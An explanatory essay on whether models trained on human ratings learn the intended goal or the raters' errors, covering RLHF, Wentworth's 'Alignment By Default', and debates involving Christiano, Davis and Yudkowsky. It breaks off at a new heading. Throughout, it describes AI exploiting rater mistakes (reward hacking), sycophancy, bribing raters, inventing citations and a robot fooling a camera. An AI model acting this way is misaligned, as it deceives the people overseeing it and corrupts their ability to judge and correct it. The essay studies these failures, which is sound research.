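# Whether models trained on human judgements learn the goal or the judging process

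## What a model can learn from human judgements

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down what they want a system to do. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary. Developers therefore ask people to rate outputs, label examples or choose the better of two answers, and then train a model to reproduce those judgements or to score well by them. The judgements stand in for the *intended goal*, which is whatever the developers want the model to do or recognise. The broadest such goal is human values as a whole, but most projects aim at something much narrower, such as accurate summaries or working code.

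People judge imperfectly because they skim, get tired, follow instructions that don't cover every case, and prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on their judgements may learn the goal they were trying to apply, or it may learn how they actually judge, mistakes included. Both lead to the same answer on most inputs, so the difference is easy to miss. It matters most where people judge badly, because a model that learned how they judge would repeat their mistakes when a developer relies on it there.

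John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, he argued that a model can learn the goal if the data are good enough to identify it but too poor to reveal how the judging works. He doubted that such data exist. His argument depends on how human judgements get into a model.

### From judgements to a trained model

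Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes them slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to what actually came next. No one labels the texts as good or bad at this stage. But predicting what people write requires a lot of information about what they want and how they flatter, bluff and get things wrong.

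*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, labels or rewards. In the simplest version, developers collect questions and answers that people wrote or approved, and train the model to predict the answers. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, so it can reuse whatever the model already represents.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is less direct. *RENEW* (2026), which applies RLHF to models of an environment's dynamics, defines it as a class of methods for learning a reward function from human judgements, typically choices between two stretches of behaviour. The paper credits RLHF to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. With a language model, these are choices between two answers to the same request. Raters can also score each answer separately, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the pairwise choice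 as one of the simplest and most common forms of feedback.

The choices then train a *reward model*, a model that predicts human ratings and whose scores developers use to train another model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, r. The number gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

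P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

so only the gap between the two scores counts. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 2.2 predicts that judges will choose A nine times in ten. Training adjusts the parameters until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible.

This procedure fits the raters' choices without reference to the intended goal. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer a hidden strength and treats each recorded choice as a noisy reflection of it. *Random errors*, which are labelling mistakes that follow no pattern a learner could predict, do little lasting harm because they tend to cancel over many comparisons. This does not happen with *systematic errors*, which recur in recognisable situations. If raters reliably choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the model assigns the confident answer the higher strength.

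Reward models usually start as pretrained language models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preference data, built its conventional reward models by adding one layer for the score to an existing chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It also trained generative reward models, a newer kind that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. Starting these from the same chat model did not work, so the paper used a related model that reasons before it responds. Both kinds of reward model already had what they learned in pretraining when they began training on the raters' choices, which is the situation Wentworth had in mind.

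In the remaining step, reinforcement learning, a second model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the second model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the intended goal. If the model can produce answers that score well without meeting the goal, heavy optimisation for high scores will tend to find them.

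### Goal, process or cue

Suppose a company wants accurate summaries of long reports and pays people to compare pairs of summaries. The raters have ten minutes for each pair, so they check only the claims about the opening pages. Careful summaries also tend to be longer, so the longer summary usually wins. A reward model that fits these choices may have learned to favour summaries that are accurate throughout, summaries that are accurate about the opening pages, or longer summaries.

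The model may have learned accuracy, the intended goal. It may have learned the *data-collection process*, meaning everything besides the intended goal that determines the recorded judgements, which here is the ten-minute limit and the habit of checking only the opening pages. Or it may have learned a *surface cue*, a simple feature, such as length, that correlates with the judgements but is neither the goal nor a model of the judges.

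A model of the judging process will normally include the goal, because the raters care about accuracy and predicting their choices well requires knowing what accuracy is. The model also includes a description of where the raters stop caring about accuracy, and in exactly those cases its output follows their judgement instead of the goal.

Wentworth used the phrase "data-collection process" broadly. It includes signalling (writers' wish to look good to their readers) when the data are writing about ethics, and people's mistakes when the data are their choices. It also includes rating instructions, raters' pay and the software they use. The argument in *Alignment By Default* depends little on the exact data or the type of learning, because he holds that any way of collecting data on what people want is at best a proxy for it.

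A tester can check whether a model has learned the goal by finding inputs on which the goal and the recorded judgements diverge, and seeing which of them the model follows. For the summaries, a tester might write two of equal length, one accurate throughout and the other smoother and right about the opening pages, but with a false claim about a late chapter. A reward model that has learned accuracy scores the first summary higher, even though hurried raters pick the second.

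Many real projects cannot run the test, because it requires an independent way of knowing the right answer and evidence of what the raters would have chosen. Ordinary accuracy figures are a poor substitute. The same raters usually label both the training and the held-out examples, so a model that copies their mistakes is marked correct.

A model that follows human judgements where they depart from the goal has learned something other than the goal, but its behaviour may not show what. Suppose a reward model prefers a smoothly written summary with a late error. It may represent the raters as people who stop checking after a few pages, or it may have learned only that smooth prose tends to win. Either would lead to the same choice on this pair and on many others.

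To tell whether a reward model has learned to model its raters or only to prefer smooth prose, a tester has to change how the raters would react while keeping the prose smooth. For example, the prose could be so slick that it reads like advertising and puts raters off. A reward model that models the raters should then lower its score, while one that only prefers smoothness should not. The prompt could instead mention that this batch of raters had a full day and a list of known errors, though that test works only if the reward model can use the information. A reward model that had learned a large enough set of cues, such as favouring smooth summaries and penalising sales talk, would also pass many of these tests. Once those cues predict nearly everything the raters do, whether they amount to a model of the raters depends on how the network works internally, or on what it does in situations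 nobody has tried yet.

The distinction still matters in practice. A developer who discovers that a reward model favours length can balance the lengths in the training data. A model that represents what raters fail to check is harder to fix, because it can give high scores to kinds of errors that no rater has encountered, provided raters would miss them.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth begins with pretraining and asks what it would mean for a predictive model to contain knowledge of human values. He imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. Because it predicts everything they do, it in one sense contains everything there is to know about their values. But nobody could give those values to another system as a target without first specifying which pattern in the simulated molecules counts as the values. He calls this specification the embedding. He argues that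 accurate prediction guarantees that the values are somewhere in the model, and that the difficulty is identifying them.

He observes that a molecular simulation of a forest has no simple representation of "tree" either. Yet trained neural networks often represent the concept very simply, for example as the activity of one neuron or one direction in the joint activity of a few, and this happens across different architectures and datasets. He attributes this to "tree" being a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different learners form because it summarises what matters for prediction elsewhere. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk make no difference to anything far away, because noise in between destroys that information. The information that remains at a distance is roughly what the word "tree" conveys, so a network with limited capacity does better to represent this summary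 than the individual molecules.

A few labelled examples can identify a concept if it already stands out. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* noted that human brains and image-recognition networks both seem to form the concept of a tree, but neither seems to form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part". The reviewer compared labelled examples to a stranger pointing at two power outlets when you share no language. You would assume the stranger meant power outlets, even though "places to keep screwdrivers away from" fits just as well.

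Wentworth then suggested that values are part of what the abstraction "human" summarises, much as branching patterns are part of what the abstraction "tree" summarises. He estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, end up with a simple embedding of human values.

Readers commonly took him to be saying that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, but he corrected this in a later comment under the essay. He is confident only that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, and not about quantum fields or random subsets of atoms. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. This is a weaker claim than the essay's wording suggested. He has since said that the 70% figure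 covered both the claim about inputs and the general hypothesis of natural abstractions, and has raised it to at least 85%. A model with clean concepts of people, pain and promises has the concepts needed to describe human values, but it may still lack any simple internal feature that represents those values.

The other half of the argument concerns fine-tuning, in which developers collect data on what people want and use them to train a learner with access to the pretrained model. With good, plentiful data, the learner would end up modelling the process that produced them. Wentworth therefore assumes that the data are so noisy that human values fit them as well as the data-collection process does. Many other hypotheses would fit such data too, but the pretrained model already contains an easy-to-use representation of human values (if the first half of the argument holds), so the learner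 can quickly score well by using it. If the data are noisy enough, training never leads the learner to model the process directly, even though doing so would score better still. Wentworth describes the resulting system as using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

This works only within what Wentworth called the *window*. The data must be informative enough for the learner to tell that it should use human values, but not informative enough for it to work out exactly how people produced the data. Wentworth wrote that the window "may not even exist". He expected most objectives used in training to miss it, because they are such bad proxies that even a little data is enough to tell them apart from human values. Any hope he had rested on developers trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want.

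He gave this second half a 10–20% chance if the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10% for the short term. For the long term he suggested perhaps half that. He thought the most likely failure was that the original problem would recur in developers' own choices, because developers who keep whatever seems to work select for systems that look right to them but may not be right.

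Wentworth noted that the story also applies to training for other tasks. So researchers can look for the window in experiments with much simpler goals than human values, where a tester can check what the right answer is.

### The window in numbers

In the exchange under the essay, Wentworth and a second reviewer restated the argument in terms of complexity. The reviewer imagined a learner with many observations and few labels. If the rule behind the labels is short to describe once the learner has learned from the observations, the learner needs few labels to find it. Wentworth agreed, and said his path requires only that human values, whatever they are, add little complexity to a system that has already learned many natural abstractions.

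Statisticians have a standard way to reason about such trade-offs, the minimum description length principle. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states its simplest version. Given data D, choose the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the data with the hypothesis in hand. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(D|H). An event to which the hypothesis gave a 90% chance costs 0.152 bits, and one to which it gave a 10% chance costs 3.322 bits, so surprises are expensive. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, read the first term as a penalty: a hypothesis that takes more bits to describe has to save correspondingly more on the data.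 The second term is also, up to the choice of units, the quantity that training a reward model minimises.

In a hypothetical case, raters compare pairs of answers. On 95% of the pairs, they pick the better answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are random. In each of the other pairs, one answer is flattering but false, and raters pick the worse answer 90% of the time. A surface cue, such as length, predicts 70% of all their choices. There are three hypotheses about what a model could learn from these choices.

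The cue hypothesis says that raters follow the cue 70% of the time. Its cost per comparison is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits.

The goal hypothesis says that raters pick the better answer 90% of the time, on every pair. In fact they do so in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases, so its cost is

0.86 × 0.152 + 0.14 × 3.322 = 0.596 bits.

The goal-plus-bias hypothesis adds that on pairs with a flattering falsehood the raters reverse themselves. It is right 90% of the time everywhere and costs

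0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

Goal plus bias fits the comparisons best, but it also takes the most bits to describe. Suppose the goal takes 60 bits more to describe than the cue, and the raters' bias adds another 200. The goal uses 0.881 − 0.596 = 0.285 fewer bits per comparison than the cue, so it makes up its 60 bits after 60 / 0.285, or about 210 comparisons. Goal plus bias uses 0.596 − 0.469 = 0.127 fewer bits per comparison than the goal, so it makes up its 200 bits after about 1,580. (The divisions use unrounded figures.) The window in which the goal has the lowest total lies between those two numbers. The table gives the total bits for each hypothesis, leaving out the description of the cue, which would add the same amount to all three.

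| Comparisons | Cue | Goal | Goal plus bias | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 120 | 307 | Cue |
| 500 | 441 | 358 | 494 | Goal |
| 1,000 | 881 | 656 | 729 | Goal |
| 3,000 | 2,644 | 1,847 | 1,667 | Goal plus bias |

The upper edge of the window depends entirely on the flattering pairs. Each one saves the goal-plus-bias hypothesis about 2.5 bits on average, so about 79 of them offset its extra 200 bits. At 5% of the data, that many appear in about 1,580 comparisons. The window widens if flattering pairs are rarer. If flattering falsehoods appeared in 1% of pairs and the cue still predicted 70% of choices, the goal would lead from about 155 comparisons to about 7,890. The raters' random errors never close the window, because they add bits under every hypothesis and no hypothesis can predict them.

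A bias that takes fewer bits to describe shortens the window in which the goal alone leads. By the time the goal overtakes the cue, at 210 comparisons, the learner has seen only ten or eleven flattering pairs, which provide about 27 bits of evidence for the bias. If the bias takes fewer bits than that to describe, the window disappears. With a 20-bit bias, for instance, goal plus bias overtakes the cue at about 194 comparisons, so the learner goes straight from the cue to a model of the raters.

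Much therefore depends on two description lengths that were made up for the example. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another. For a pretrained model, pretraining in effect supplies the code, so whatever the model already represents takes few bits to describe. Wentworth in effect hopes that pretraining gives the goal a short description. But pretraining text also contains many examples of people falling for flattery, and a model that has learned this well may need very few bits to describe the raters' weakness. Pretraining can lower both edges of the window at once, and the arithmetic doesn't show which edge falls faster.

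The example also shows that models can have similar overall accuracy even when they have learned different things. A model of the goal matches 86% of new choices by the same raters, and a model of the goal plus the bias matches 90%, so a developer who goes by the score will keep the biased model. The gap is much larger on the flattering pairs alone, where the first model agrees with the raters 10% of the time and the second agrees 90% of the time.

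Neural networks follow this rule only roughly. No training algorithm adds up description lengths, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether this kind of reasoning holds for networks with enough parameters to memorise their training sets. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the rule holds approximately in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) on artificial mixtures of tasks, such as estimating the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. A network could memorise the urns used in training or learn a general method that works for any urn. Memorising fits the training data better, but takes more bits to describe as the number of urns grows. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first behaved like the general method, then drifted towards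 memorising as training went on.

That drift resembles the upper edge of the window, where a simpler hypothesis gives way to one that fits better. The researchers captured it with a formula for the log-odds of memorising over generalising:

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits each example, and ΔK^β is the difference between the strategies' complexities after each is raised to the power β. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. They fitted γ, α and β to some of the runs. On each of the three kinds of task, the balance between strategies given by the formula correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the balance they measured in the networks.

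Under the plain description-length rule, α would be 0 and β would be 1, but the networks departed from both values. Evidence accumulated more slowly than in proportion to N, and wider networks penalised complexity less, so they memorised more readily. If the same applied in the rater case, slower accumulation would move the two edges further apart, and a lighter penalty would shift both towards fewer comparisons. How far this carries over is uncertain, because the networks were small, they saw freshly generated data at every step whereas fine-tuning draws on a fixed stock of labels, and neither of the competing strategies was a model of a human judge.

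## Two predictions about which the model will learn

Pretraining gives a model concepts of what people want and of how they make mistakes. Some alignment researchers expect a model trained on human judgements to rely mainly on its concept of the goal, so that the raters' mistakes make it slightly worse without changing what it has learned. Others expect that as models improve, they will learn to predict the raters' mistakes too, because doing so fits the data better. Much of the argument took place in dialogues and comments on LessWrong, and both sides use a distinction that Paul Christiano drew in 2015.

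### Reasoning with human concepts or about humans

Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped to develop RLHF, set out the distinction in the essay "Two Kinds of Generalization". Suppose people label videos by what they show, and a developer trains a system to produce the same labels. The system might be what Christiano calls a human classifier, which predicts the label a person would give. Or it might contain a generative model, which relates descriptions to the videos that would fit them, roughly as a human brain does.

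A human classifier and a system with a generative model would give the same label to nearly every ordinary video. They may differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. Some people would take the money, so the human may answer "apple", while the system with a generative model answers that the video shows some text. Such videos hardly ever turn up by chance, but they do turn up if something searches for the input most likely to get the label "apple". The more powerful the search, the more likely it is to find a bribe or a threat that works.

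A system that reasons with human concepts can still make human mistakes. It may misjudge an optical illusion because it processes images much as people do, even though it does not represent anyone looking at them. But offering the labeller money does not change its answer.

Christiano argued that which kind of system emerges depends on how the search for a good predictor measures simplicity. If the search favors short programs, it tends to find the human classifier. A short program can run for a very long time, so it could describe a world with people in it and simulate them until one of them supplies a label. A search for small circuits tends to find the generative model instead. Each step of a circuit's computation needs its own components, so simulating a person takes an enormous circuit, while identifying a video's contents directly takes a much smaller one.

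Neural networks are closer to circuits in this respect, since a network of a given size does a limited amount of computing each time it runs. This favours the generative model, but not decisively, because a large network has room for a rough model of people, which is enough to predict that people take bribes.

Christiano returned to the problem in a 2021 report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. Their main example is a vault that protects a diamond. One AI model, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Developers then train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

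Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. If the predictor represents the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there, because the person watching would think so.

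All the training labels in the vault example are correct, so the human simulator gains no advantage by predicting people's mistakes. Both reporters fit the data, and the result depends on which one the training method finds more easily. Wentworth's case is harder because his labels contain systematic errors, which give a model of the judges an advantage.

A preference for small models helps the direct translator as long as predictors represent the world much as we do, and may start to help the human simulator once they don't. The direct translator has to connect the predictor's concepts with human ones. This connection may be short if the predictor represents the vault in terms of objects and places, as people do, but it gets longer the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours. The human simulator needs a description of how people draw conclusions from footage, which stays the same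 length however sophisticated the predictor becomes. The predictor may already have most of this description if its training data included people.

The direct translator seems likely to need less computation, because the predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, whereas a human simulator still has to work out how a person would interpret the footage. But this advantage can also disappear. A human simulator can use an approximation of the person that takes little computation, and a direct translator may need a lot of computation to interpret an unfamiliar internal state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that had one plausible way to fail. Their counterexamples show that a method could fail, but are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training would go wrong.

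### The case for the goal

Zack Davis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, made the hopeful case in a 2023 dialogue between Simplicia, who is encouraged by language models, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in catastrophe. Simplicia points out that image networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from twenty wrong labels for every right one, as long as the right label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings wouldn't likewise cause only a small loss of performance.

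Simplicia argues mostly from what sort of thing a language model is. She says that these models, in Christiano's terms, seem to reason with human concepts rather than about humans. She knows that a model can describe how to cheat. When Davis asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, how a system might get good ratings, the seventh of its eight ideas was to offer incentives for mislabelling. Simplicia answers that GPT-4 can explain bribery because people have written about it, and that this doesn't mean GPT-4 is trying to get high ratings itself.

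Simplicia also distrusts arguments about ideal learners. She agrees that if developers searched all possible programs for the one that collected the most reward, they would get something that only wanted control of the reward. But actual training starts from a pretrained network, adjusts it in small steps and stops early. It makes behaviour that earned reward more common, which is different from producing a system that plans to get reward. She compares this to her attitude to heroin, which she avoids because taking it would make her want more. A model that developers have rewarded for honest, helpful behaviour in safe settings might similarly keep behaving that way even when it could score better by doing something else.

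Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the model it started from. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Training then maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Simplicia expects some sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. But a model that spontaneously threatened or bribed its raters would have moved a long way from its starting point, so she expects the penalty to prevent it.

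Davis rebuts this himself, in Doomimir's voice, arguing that the divergence becomes very large only when the trained model does things that the starting model would almost never do, and that text from the internet contains plenty of threats and promises. A hypothetical example shows how little protection the penalty may give. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers flatter the user with something false, and that training produces a model that always answers the way the starting model does in that 1%. The divergence is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per answer. With β at 0.1, training favours the change if flattering answers score more than about 0.66 above the average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means that raters prefer the flattering answer about two times in three. The calculation would be the same if the 1% were unusually careful answers, because the penalty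 discourages rare behaviour whether it is good or bad.

Simplicia's confidence also depends on how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. She says she would be very nervous if developers were going to build powerful general systems with reinforcement learning alone. In 2023 she could reasonably describe RLHF as a small adjustment to a model that had learned nearly everything from text. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, so her argument fits today's systems less well than it fitted GPT-4. They have a commercial reason to do this. As another participant in the discussion objected, a model that imitates human thinking can't do much better than people, and developers want systems that can.

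Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, supports a more limited version of the hopeful view. In her review of *Alignment By Default*, she restated its argument in terms of many observations and few labels. She was confident that someone could make this version rigorous, and it doesn't depend on the system being a neural network. She was interested in how developers could deliberately use pretraining to learn human values from a smaller dataset, or to generalise better from one of the same size, and cared little whether alignment happens "by default".

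Kosoy pointed out that a system that needs fewer labels still needs some, so its developers have to assume something about how the labels relate to human values, and they may assume wrongly. She thought the problem gets worse if the AI can influence its users or tamper with its own inputs. Then even a system that predicts everything it can observe may be unable to infer the right values, because its observations also fit strange hypotheses, such as that the user has been play-acting all along. Kosoy also worried about hypotheses that predict well at first in order to gain influence over the system. Wentworth replied that such a hypothesis loses influence whenever it sacrifices accuracy, but this did not reassure Kosoy, because the hypothesis might only need to cause one irreversible action.

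Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested aiming at "being helpful" instead of human values. Steven Byrnes, who also reviewed *Alignment By Default*, objected to human values as a target. If "human values" means whatever an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection, he said he wouldn't recognise the concept even after seeing ten examples. If it means what people use the phrase to mean, a model can learn that from text, but Byrnes called it "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". He preferred concepts such as following human norms or trying to do what the programmer wants.

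People probably agree more about which answers are helpful than about what is ultimately valuable, so a modest number of labels could identify helpfulness more reliably. The labels would still contain the raters' mistakes, because a rater who can't tell that an answer is false will mark it as helpful.

John Maxwell, who also discussed Wentworth's essay, made two practical proposals for getting a model to learn the goal rather than the judging process. The first was to withhold data that would reveal how the labels were produced. A model trained without any information about a rating project should be less able to model that project.

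Wentworth's reply depends on his broad use of "data-collection process". A developer could delete the rating instructions and everything written about the raters, but the process in his sense also includes people's wish to look good and their ordinary errors of judgement. A model can learn about both from almost any large collection of human text. Developers who removed all such text would also remove much of what the model needs in order to learn what people care about.

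Maxwell's second proposal was to mislabel some examples deliberately and see how the model labels similar ones. Suppose a developer gives the wrong label to every summary that mentions a particular city, then tests the model on new summaries that mention it. The model is following the goal if it labels them correctly, but has learned something about how the labels were produced if it doesn't. Because the developer knows the right answers, the test doesn't require a standard better than the raters, which is usually hard to find.

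The planted mistakes have to follow a pattern, because no model can predict random mistakes on new examples. There also have to be enough of them. In the earlier worked example, a bias that took 200 bits to describe needed about 79 flattering pairs before it was worth learning, so a model that ignores ten planted mistakes may have seen too few. Even a well-designed test only covers the planted error. A model might ignore an arbitrary rule about a city and still learn the raters' bias toward confident answers, because pretraining text is full of people believing confident nonsense.

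Some people think Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10% is too low because it sets too high a standard for success. One commenter argued that developers might get partial alignment by default and strengthen it with safeguards designed for systems whose goals they don't fully trust, such as limits on what the system can affect. On this view, a model that has learned an imperfect version of the goal could still be useful and reasonably safe, depending on how imperfect that version is and whether the safeguards cover the cases where it goes wrong.

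### The case for the raters' mistakes

Wentworth thought Davis's dialogue left out the standard reply to the point about noisy labels, which he quoted from a 2022 list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the errors and gives high scores to the cases that cause them. He regards this as a fact about the raters, not the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm only finds the errors more reliably. He thinks that if a system learned and maximised the ratings perfectly, the people who gave them would die.

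The part about prediction is hard to dispute, given that raters do make systematic errors. The conclusion also depends on trained models coming close enough to the best predictor for those errors to matter, and on something then searching for situations that exploit them. Davis's objections concern these later steps.

A card example, adapted from a commenter's, shows why tolerance of random errors gives so little reassurance. Suppose every card in a deck has a 0 on it, and someone replaces a third of the cards with 1s. If the replacements are in random positions, the best guess for each card is still 0, which is right for every card in the original deck. If every third card is a replacement, the best strategy is to guess 1 at every third position, which is wrong for a third of the original deck. Both decks have the same proportion of wrong cards, but in the second a learner can predict where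 they will be.

On the flattering pairs in the earlier worked example, as in the second deck, the wrong answer is the most common label, so the evidence that networks can ignore a minority of wrong labels doesn't apply.

Chris Leong raised a different objection. Even if human values have a simple representation in a pretrained model, he argued, a system that predicts text very well will also have concepts of what people *say* about values, and probably several, because different groups say different things. If developers collect data by asking people, one of these concepts will match the data better than the values themselves do. The more of these concepts there are, the more likely one of them is to be the best match.

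Wentworth agreed, and said this was exactly why he expected alignment by default to fail even if models form natural abstractions. He had used basically this reasoning to arrive at his estimate of 10–20% for the fine-tuning half of his argument. When Leong asked whether he had since changed that estimate, he said it still felt about right.

Leong's objection makes the window look narrower than it did in the worked example, where a bias that took only 20 bits to describe closed it altogether. A concept of what people say about values might take that few bits to describe for a pretrained model, because the model already has the concept and the learner only has to pick it out. Leong wondered whether developers could temporarily remove such concepts and then train the model on human judgements, leaving the underlying values as the best remaining match. He thought the concepts to remove might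 be easier to identify than the values, though he didn't expect the idea to work. The idea also assumes that the model separates values from what people say about them, which a model that has learned about human values mostly from what people say may not do.

In the comments on Davis's dialogue, Wentworth took over the part of Doomimir, warning readers that he wouldn't necessarily say all of it himself, especially the harsh parts. His Doomimir begins with the $100 offer. He argues that a model doesn't need superhuman intelligence to learn that offering money can change someone's answer, since people work it out easily. He adds that a model can benefit from its raters' mistakes without a complete theory of the raters, because it can learn to predict the mistakes one at a time. He cites a simulated robot that won approval by holding its hand between the camera and a ball, so that it appeared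 to be grasping the ball. Simplicia replies that the robot learned from scratch, without pretraining.

Doomimir thinks pretraining makes things worse by making raters easier to exploit. He argues that a model that has read the internet already associates bribes with favourable answers, so it has almost nothing left to learn about that link. Nothing about predicting internet text would lead the model to avoid using the link either. He says people who work with RLHF have told him that larger models exploit rater mistakes more. Simplicia reasonably asks for details, and without them the anecdote is weak evidence.

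She also asks why GPT-4 doesn't threaten or bribe its raters if it is clever enough to think of it. Wentworth answers that this wouldn't work, because raters know that the model can't hurt them and has no money. He recalls a Boy Scouts exercise in which one partner kept a fist closed and the other tried to talk them into opening it. As he remembers it, threats and empty promises failed, and only two people succeeded. One handed over a dollar, and the other, Wentworth, tricked his partner into thinking that the exercise had finished.

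So he expects models to learn to make errors that raters don't notice. If raters believe a popular falsehood, a model may learn to repeat it even though its training data includes work by experts who know better. If detailed citations impress raters who have no time to look them up, a model may learn to invent them. Raters judge advice as soon as they read it, so a model may learn to ignore harms that appear only years later, as those of leaded petrol did.

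A model could learn any of these habits without representing its raters. For example, it might invent citations only because detailed citations, a surface cue, had scored well.

Simplicia's best hope is that people can study today's models and fix what goes wrong before more powerful ones arrive. Wentworth replies that this works only for failures that developers notice. If people reward a model for writing code in which they find no security flaws, flaws that nobody can find don't lower its score, and developers have no reason to think anything needs fixing. Simplicia also cites an experiment in which moderate training improved a model's summaries and further training made them worse. Wentworth raises the same objection, because human raters were still the judges and the experiment could not have revealed a mistake that they all shared.

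Others in the discussion objected that Wentworth had argued for the direction of the effect but not its size. Pretraining might make raters easier to exploit, they said, but it might also make the exploits milder and give the model a much better understanding of what raters want. They added that current systems mostly behave acceptably, and that Wentworth's argument has to be strong enough to outweigh that observation. One of them also argued that repeated fixes work only because good behaviour carries over, at least to some extent, from the cases developers tested to cases they didn't.

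That last point is fair, but it doesn't help much with errors that developers share with the raters. People would observe that systems mostly behave acceptably whether a model had learned the goal or had learned what looks acceptable to them. Wentworth's own evidence has a similar weakness, since nobody can count errors that nobody can detect. He recognised this and called for experiments with a standard of correctness better than the labels used in training.

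### Changes of position, and the questions that remain

The people who made these arguments have mostly adjusted them without changing sides. Wentworth became more confident that models form the concepts his argument needs, but not more hopeful about what happens when people train them on ratings. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had cited models' tolerance of noisy labels against Yudkowsky, clarified that he expected labelling mistakes to cause some meaningful problems, but denied that they were an obvious route to catastrophe. Davis continued the argument in another dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, in which Simplicia returns to Doomimir because a couple of points still confuse her.

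In August 2025 Byrnes restated the trade-off behind the window for a hypothetical kind of AI that learns in a brain-like way. Too much training fits the system's desires so closely to the reward that the system exploits the reward's errors, and too little leaves its desires poorly specified. He thought simply stopping early was too crude a solution. Yudkowsky's emphasis has shifted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, relies mainly on the claim that training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers train for. If that is right, a model may end up with neither the intended goal nor an interest in its raters' approval. In February 2026 a LessWrong essay used jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules with unusual prompts) to argue against alignment by default. Jailbreaks are evidence that training fails to cover some situations, though they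 needn't involve a rater's mistake.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that experiments could establish. One is how often most raters choose the worse answer in a kind of case that a model can recognise, since these are the errors that matter here. The rarer such cases are, the wider the window. The overall error rate is a poor guide to how common they are, as the decks of cards show.

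Another question is whether models learn the task before they learn the errors, and whether this changes with size. One participant in the discussion of Davis's dialogue argued that developers could usually keep performance from falling by stopping training at the right moment, but only if the errors come later. He pictured two curves showing how well models of increasing size learn the task and the errors. If the error curve starts later but rises faster, a larger model could do worse than a smaller one. Even when the errors do come later, stopping training before the model learns them may also prevent it from fully learning the task.

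Both sides expect pretraining to help the model learn, but they disagree about what it helps the model learn. Researchers could test this by training models with different amounts of pretraining on the same flawed labels, then comparing their answers in cases where the labels are reliably wrong. Simplicia should expect more pretraining to bring the answers closer to the truth in those cases, while Doomimir should expect it to bring them closer to the labels.

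A model that reproduces its raters' errors may have learned a few habits or something general about the raters. To tell which, researchers would need a weakness that the raters have but that never affected the training labels. If the model exploits that weakness, it must have learned to do so from something other than the labels, most likely from what it learned about people in pretraining.

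## The proposal to model raters' errors explicitly

Simplicia and Doomimir both assume that developers train a model on flawed judgements without telling it how raters made them. Other researchers would give the learner that information. If a developer knows that hurried raters check only the opening pages of a report, the training method can treat their approval of a summary as evidence about those pages only. This reverses Wentworth's condition for success, because developers describe the data-collection process to the learner so that it can correct for the errors the process introduces.

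### What the usual formula assumes

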